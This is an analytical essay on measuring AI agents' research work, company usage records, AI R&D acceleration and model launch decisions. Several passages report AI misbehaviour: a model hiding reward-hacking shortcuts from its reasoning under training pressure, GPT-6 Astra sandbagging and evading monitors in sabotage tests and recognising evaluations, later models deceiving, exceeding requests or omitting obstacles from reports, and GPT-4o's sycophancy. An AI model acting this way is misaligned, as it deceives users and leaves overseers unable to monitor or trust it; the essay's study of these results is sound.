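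Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searches the files for a number would accept around nine in ten of these. A stricter program, which also checks whether the surrounding words fit the source, certified about a quarter of the claims it examined, and people agreed with it on 78 out of 85. Most of the claims it couldn't certify were also traceable. A company could reasonably use it to decide which numbers a person should check, but not which papers to reject.

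### A measure that improved while the behaviour got worse

Records become less trustworthy if training rewards a model for making them look good. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and terms associated with taking shortcuts to a high score became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone tracking only the terms in its reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was cheating less.

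If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

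The signs in the solutions are a proxy too, and one small run can't show how common the effect is. But a company that trained research agents on reviewers' scores would take a similar risk. The agents might learn to leave out the evidence that their work was unsound, and Litvak's reviewers were worst at finding that kind of fault.

### The price of settling a live result

Language models can check the record behind a paper fairly quickly. Grading a submission for *Into the Unknown* took an average of 28 minutes of running time, compared with more than 14 hours for an agent to produce one, although scientists first had to set out what a good answer to each problem would need. Such a check can establish that a number came from the run the paper describes, but not that the conclusion is true. For example, the shadow agent that declared its detector impossible had run the tests it reported, but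 they were too small to support the claim.

Suppose a team reports that a new optimizer gains 0.6 points over three runs, and an AI reviewer examines the result. The reviewer could find the gain in the logs and rule out unequal tuning or leaked test text, but a lucky result would pass those checks too. To tell luck from a real improvement, the team needs seven runs with each optimizer. Those 14 runs would cost $1,400 in total at 40 H100 hours each, or $105,000 at 3,000 hours each. Even then, the team would have an answer only for the model size it tested. If it can afford only one run at full size, it has to decide whether to believe the result before anyone can grade that decision.

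## Records of AI use in research inside AI companies

AI companies use agents for real research every day and keep records of what the agents do. A task enters these records because a researcher wanted it done, whether or not a program can grade it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released figures on this work, so we can compare how agents perform on benchmarks with how they perform in actual research.

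### How OpenAI counts a success

*Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI used an agentic AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time each would have taken a person. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

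Leaving out uncertain outcomes brings back a milder form of the gradability filter. A log will usually show whether a crashing script ran after an agent tried to fix it, but not whether the agent gave a good answer when a researcher asked which of five ideas to test. Suppose the classifier can tell whether 70 of 100 tasks succeeded, and finds that 35 did. The reported success rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent, depending on the other 30 tasks.

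OpenAI updated its method for a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours. For tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

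An agent that needs help can still succeed. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, an unassisted success rate of 35 per cent would mean that agents finished more than 70 per cent of these tasks with or without help. It would be useful to know what the interventions were, because supplying a missing file is very different from telling an agent that its conclusion is wrong.

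Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI put unassisted success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Ease of grading doesn't explain this difference, since a program can test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs, while someone watching a training run has to decide whether an odd movement in the loss matters. RE-Bench includes a small task similar to writing serving code, in which the agent writes fast code for a graphics processor. Perhaps OpenAI's coding tasks were longer, or the code had to fit into a large existing system, which is where METR's maintainers found so many faults.

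### What researchers keep for themselves

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI R&D tasks, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that agents make few of the decisions, because even an agent that chose every experiment in a project would write far more code than planning.

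According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

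People aren't neutral judges of who had an idea, and a sample of ideas used in a finished model leaves out any that an agent proposed and nobody tried. But these researchers use agents all day, and they complain about the same weakness that critics say benchmarks can't detect.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the company records with benchmark time horizons, using horizons at 80 per cent success. For the benchmarks, he estimated the horizon METR would measure from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. For matching models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one he derived for Google from figures in the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

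Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the horizons at work:

$$\frac{26.7}{133} \approx 0.20 \text{ hours} = 12 \text{ minutes} \qquad\qquad \frac{26.7}{177} \approx 0.15 \text{ hours} = 9 \text{ minutes}$$

On these figures, agents would succeed 80% of the time only on researchers' tasks that take a person up to about ten minutes. The corresponding models would have benchmark horizons of more than six hours.

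Naam blames selection bias, arguing that evaluators have had to rely on tasks that a program can grade. This favours clearly defined work over the messier work of real jobs, even in computer science. He credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it, for example with the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November.

The curve that METR uses to calculate time horizons can fit both a horizon of 12 minutes and a success rate of 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's two October bands have midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale. The curve through the success rates at those midpoints, 46 and 35 per cent, crosses 50 per cent at 2.2 hours and 80 per cent at 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. Success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small change in the success rate moves the 80 per cent point a long way.

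Naam lists three objections from critics: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he used, and that some of the tasks in the records may be impossible.

The first has some force, because an index of test scores isn't a time horizon. Even METR's direct measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. If Naam's conversion made the benchmark horizons three or four times too long, the gap with OpenAI's records would shrink but still be about tenfold.

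Any lead Anthropic may have matters less. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his comparison may understate what the best agents do at work. But the ratios of 33 and 41 come from comparing each company's records with benchmark estimates for similar models, so they don't depend on which company is ahead. The ratios of 133 and 177 are about four times as high because they come from comparing the same records with estimates for the best models available, so differences between models inflate them.

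Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. A benchmark designer normally makes sure that a task has a solution, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to speed up code that can't go any faster. If one delegated task in five is impossible, no agent can exceed 80 per cent success at any length. To see how much this could matter, we can divide OpenAI's October success rates by the share of tasks that are possible and fit the curve again:

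| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80 per cent horizon on the rest | Remaining gap with benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 21 times |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 12 times |
| 30% | 77 minutes | 7 times |

The table assumes that impossible tasks are equally common in both bands and that Naam's benchmark horizon is right. Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks, but it would have to be very high to account for the whole gap.

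The two sources may also measure time differently. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code might take one hour on a job that would take a skilled newcomer three, so the same job could count as one hour in OpenAI's records and three on a benchmark. With that difference, and if 20 per cent of tasks were impossible, the gap would be about four. Both assumptions are guesses, so this is no better an estimate than 33, but it shows how much of the gap could come from ordinary differences in measurement.

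Naam's comparison is good evidence that a company can't use a benchmark to decide how long a job to give an agent, but much weaker evidence that the exclusion of tasks that can't be graded automatically is the reason. Results at work could also differ because instructions are vaguer, shared systems break, and a researcher may stop an agent halfway when the plan changes. OpenAI could separate these causes by sorting its delegated tasks by whether a program could have graded them, then comparing the two groups' success rates on tasks of the same length.

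### Delegation as a filter

Company records don't contain a fair sample of AI R&D either, because people choose what to hand over. Suppose a task would take a researcher $T$ hours, an agent succeeds at it with probability $p$, and writing the request and checking the result takes $c$ hours whether or not the agent succeeds. Delegating saves time on average when

$$pT > c$$

For a four-hour task with a 46 per cent chance of success, delegating saves an expected 1.84 hours ($pT$) before checking. The researcher should therefore delegate if checking takes half an hour, even though the agent will fail more often than not, but should do the task alone if checking takes two hours. We therefore expect the records to contain many failures on work that is quick to check and little work that is slow to check. Anthropic's engineers do report that they mostly hand over tasks whose results they can easily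 verify. This selection is looser than a benchmark's, because a person can do the checking, but it excludes much of the same work.

It can also change from month to month. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have altered what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent doesn't isolate an improvement in the agents. Imagine agents that succeed at 60 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of unusual ones, and never get any better. If routine tasks go from 26 to 72 per cent of what researchers delegate, overall success doubles:

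$$0.26 \times 0.6 + 0.74 \times 0.1 = 0.23 \qquad\qquad 0.72 \times 0.6 + 0.28 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

The tasks may well have become harder. OpenAI found in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks than before. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder work, success rates will understate the improvement. This could also partly explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict.

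A company can reduce the problem by counting the work that people still do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of all AI R&D that an AI system performs. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

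Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person, which understates the importance of judgment. In one case it describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The repair might have taken the engineer most of a day, and the decision a minute. An index based on working time gives that decision almost no weight, even if a wrong answer would delay the company by a week.

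### Faster progress at Anthropic

Agents may greatly speed up research even if people keep the hard decisions. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people for its November report, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power, for access to frontier agents. But the trade was hypothetical, and earlier studies have found that people misjudge how much AI helps them. The models that the research produces are more convincing evidence of any speed-up.

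Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

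METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of ECI. METR found that scores on it were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

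Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the 1.9 estimate, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR had no similar company working without AI to compare against, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

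The size of the effect surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) Greenblatt's expectation is within METR's widest range of estimates but well below its central estimate.

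### Does the missing work hold progress back?

METR's finding is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI can't do much for AI R&D until it has good research judgment. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, but the research they were part of was not well-specified, because someone had to choose the experiments, decide which gains were real and pick the changes to put into the next model. If those decisions had already been tightly limiting the pace of research, faster engineering could not have doubled it.

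The result is still consistent with a looser limit, however. If progress is proportional to the amount of research done, then by Amdahl's law a 1.9-fold speed-up requires only that the work AI did not speed up took no more than 53 per cent of researchers' time. The planning that Owen's interviewees described takes well under that share, but it could matter much more later. If such decisions take a fifth of the time and people keep making them at the old speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, a limit that a company might not notice at twice its old pace.

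Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies similar reasoning to code. Suppose a team spends half its time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs as much of that work as before. Even if coding took no time, the team's code output could only double. So if a company's code output rises much more than that, either each piece now needs less of the other work, or the company is writing a lot of code it would not have thought worth writing before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reply describes product development in which teams can test more ideas more cheaply, but find good ones about as often as before.

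There is another difficulty in what METR measured. Anthropic's index consists of benchmark scores, so it will rise faster if the company gets better at improving whatever a program can grade, regardless of what happens to everything else. Suppose that a model's abilities on gradable and ungradable work used to improve by 10 points a year each, and that they now improve by 19 and 10 points. The index would show a 1.9-fold acceleration. But if gradable work makes up 40 per cent of what matters, overall progress is

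$$0.4 \times 19 + 0.6 \times 10 = 13.6$$

points a year, which is only 1.36 times the old rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of ability, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Work aimed at a benchmark may also need less judgment. A team can tell more quickly and reliably whether a change helped when it is trying to raise a coding score than when it is trying to make a model better at choosing experiments. METR has shown that a shortage of AI judgment did not prevent faster progress on well-specified tasks. Lorica considers it unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

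METR saw evidence that might narrow these possibilities, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted information. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

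Redaction can still change what outsiders believe. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

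METR publicly concluded that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see whether METR examined the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results separately from engineering, or how much faster it thought research could go before human decisions became the limit.

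## Model launches decided across many measures

Agents now do much of OpenAI's engineering, but the company says that people still decide which models to deploy. Outsiders rarely learn much about how they decide. One exception is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

### Good scores and an uneasy feeling

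The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had checked the model in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of test questions to cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users to see how they reacted.

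The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' vague objection against the good evaluation and A/B test results. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

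The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, which helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and the flattering reply scores 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 30 per cent, the flattering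 reply wins by the same margin. OpenAI also used these ratings as a measure in its A/B tests, so the tests partly rewarded the same tendency that training had strengthened.

OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It disclosed the testers' unease only in the second account. That disclosure makes the launch look more like a decision about which evidence to trust than a result of missing data.

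That evidence was ambiguous, because "slightly off" could have meant a harmful flaw or just an unfamiliar manner. Some of the harm would also have appeared only later, because a person who gets flattering advice about a personal problem may give it a thumbs-up today and regret it months later. Pleasing users also conflicted with being honest with them. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, which wasn't what OpenAI most needed to know.

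OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also decided that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could block a launch even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem came from proxy measurements or testers' impressions. The new evaluations should help catch another sycophantic model. OpenAI will still depend on testers to notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, and on managers to listen to them.

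### Better behaved but harder to monitor

Launches have since become more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on topics such as health, hallucinations, resistance to attack, alignment and monitorability. Monitorability is how easily a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour, for example by reading its written reasoning. Some of the measures in the card moved in opposite directions.

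OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. But Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

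OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and explained why it did so despite these results. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also began monitoring all outside use of the model that involved tools, which required significant computing power.

These are sensible reasons, but they don't establish how much better behaviour must be to make up for a given loss of monitorability. The two measures also affect each other, because fewer flags can result from less misbehaviour or less detection. Transformer also raised the concern that Astra often recognised when it was being tested and might have been behaving well for that reason.

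OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that something gets better and nothing gets worse. This part of the decision was therefore easy, and a program could have made the comparison.

OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them.

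Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two models that it did release. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions are arguably also a kind of deception, so OpenAI must have been willing to accept some deception. Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores suggest alignment has worsened, because he expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve.

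A company can also delay a model when no test has failed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay to training and reports that no specific incident prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a delay to release and quotes Amodei as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Another company with the same evidence could reasonably have gone ahead.

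### A single weighted score

Companies that run many online experiments often try to make launches more mechanical with an overall evaluation criterion, a single score that they define before the experiment starts. In its simplest form it is

$$J = w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2 + \dots + w_n\Delta_n$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change that the new version makes to measure $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that measure. The company launches if $J$ is above zero by more than chance would explain. This prevents a team from looking through 50 measures afterwards and picking the ones that went up. It also forces people to discuss the weights before they know which product the weights will favour.

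People still have to set the weights, as the earlier choice between a better coder and a more honest model showed. They must also choose the measures, and anything they leave out has a weight of zero, as sycophancy did in April 2025. If OpenAI had combined its offline results and A/B measures into a weighted score, it would presumably have launched the same update with more confidence.

The length of the experiment matters as well. Suppose an update raises user satisfaction by 2 points in its first week, and the effect falls by half a point every week after that. A two-week test finds an average gain of 1.75 points. The total effect after $n$ weeks is

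$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(2 - 0.5(t-1)\big) = 2n - 0.25\,n(n-1)$$

which returns to zero after nine weeks and is negative from then on. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with updates like this one. It must then either run longer tests or find an early sign that predicts later satisfaction. Neither would catch an update whose users remain perfectly happy with flattery that does them harm.

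### A minimum for every measure

A weighted score also lets a large enough gain in one measure offset almost any decline in another. To prevent this, a company can set a minimum for each measure and launch a model only if it meets every minimum. OpenAI did this in part in 2025, since a model that failed its safety evaluations could not launch, however much users liked it.

People who set a minimum still have to decide how sure they need to be that a model meets it. Suppose a company will accept a model that gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1 per cent of a certain kind of request, and it tests each model on 300 of them. Under a strict rule, the model passes only if it gives no dangerous answers, because even one would leave the company less than 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Under a lenient rule, the model can give up to two, because its measured rate would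 still be below 1 per cent.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of passing the strict rule | Chance of passing the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (acceptable) | 22% | 81% |
| 1.5% (too high) | 1% | 17% |

The strict rule blocks most of the acceptable models, and the lenient rule lets through about one in six of the bad ones. More test requests would reduce both errors, but the company would still have to decide which error was worse. OpenAI acted cautiously in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

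By the time of the launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model anyway, because it treated the threshold as a reason to strengthen safeguards, not as a ban. OpenAI had said beforehand that it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. The company used the threshold to decide when to add protection, but people had to judge how much was enough. Amodei's proposal for the whole industry would also require judgment. Ortutay quotes him as wanting to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", and somebody would have to decide which improvements correspond to which capabilities.

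### Building a test from old launches

A benchmark designer could give an AI system the evidence a company had just before a launch and ask whether to go ahead. For the GPT-4o update, the system would get the offline results, the A/B results, the testers' comments and a list of what nobody had measured.

Public accounts are poor material for such a file. OpenAI wrote its second account after it knew the outcome, and the account mentions only a few of the testers' reactions, including the remark that the model felt slightly off. Anyone who reads that remark in a short summary will suspect that it matters, but at the time it may have been one of many comments, most of them unimportant. The story is also so well known that it was probably in a model's training data. A fair test would need complete files from cases that companies haven't made public, much as the shadow evaluations needed unpublished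 papers.

The designer would then need an answer key. Using the company's own decision would make launching the GPT-4o update the correct answer. A key based on outcomes seems better but would be incomplete because, as with the team's five ideas, the company never sees the result of the option it rejected. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could find out how much harm or good the model would have done. The benchmark would therefore contain plenty of bad launches but hardly any models that a company was wrong to hold back, so a system that always advised caution might score well. An A/B test does show both outcomes, because some users get the new model and others don't, but only for the length of the test and only on the measures the company collects.

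Launch outcomes, like the results of chosen experiments, also depend on luck. Benchmark designers could allow for this by asking for probabilities, such as the chance that the company will withdraw the model within a month. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one of 20 launches ends in withdrawal, a system that forecasts 5 per cent every time scores 0.048. Raising the forecast to 30 per cent for the withdrawn model improves the score to 0.027, but raising it for three successful launches as well gives a score of 0.040.

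A program can calculate this, and the same forecasts would be useful to a real launch committee. But withdrawal is only a proxy for a bad launch, because companies sometimes withdraw a harmless model after an outcry or keep a harmful one that sells well. A good forecast also doesn't settle whether the risk was worth taking.

Other parts of the decision are easier to grade. The designer could change one fact in a file, as Ebadian and colleagues did with experiment designs, and see whether the advice changes sensibly. A system that approves a model and then rejects a version that is better on one measure and equal on all the others has made a mistake, however it weighs the measures. The designer could also ask what the company should test before deciding. In the GPT-4o case, a good answer would include sycophancy, and a grader could check for it. These tests don't require agreement on whether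 to launch, so they could cover quite a lot of a system's competence, but they leave out the choice between competing objectives.

### How often the testers are right

The GPT-4o case is not enough evidence that companies should generally trust their testers over their metrics. OpenAI's managers were also using judgment when they decided that the metrics mattered more, and the testers' judgment turned out to be better. It's also impossible to tell from a single failure how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

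Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 40 of those 50. If they also feel uneasy about 380 of the 950 harmless updates, only 40 of their 420 warnings are right, or just under 10 per cent. If they feel uneasy about only 48 of the harmless updates, about 45 per cent of their warnings are right. The GPT-4o case fits both possibilities equally well. Even if just under 10 per cent of the warnings are right, a company should heed them if preventing one harmful launch justifies nine or ten needless delays, as it may well for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

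To learn which possibility is closer to the truth, a company would have to record its testers' views before every launch, including the uneventful ones. This would be slow. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, if 5 per cent of updates were harmful, it would release a harmful one roughly every four years.
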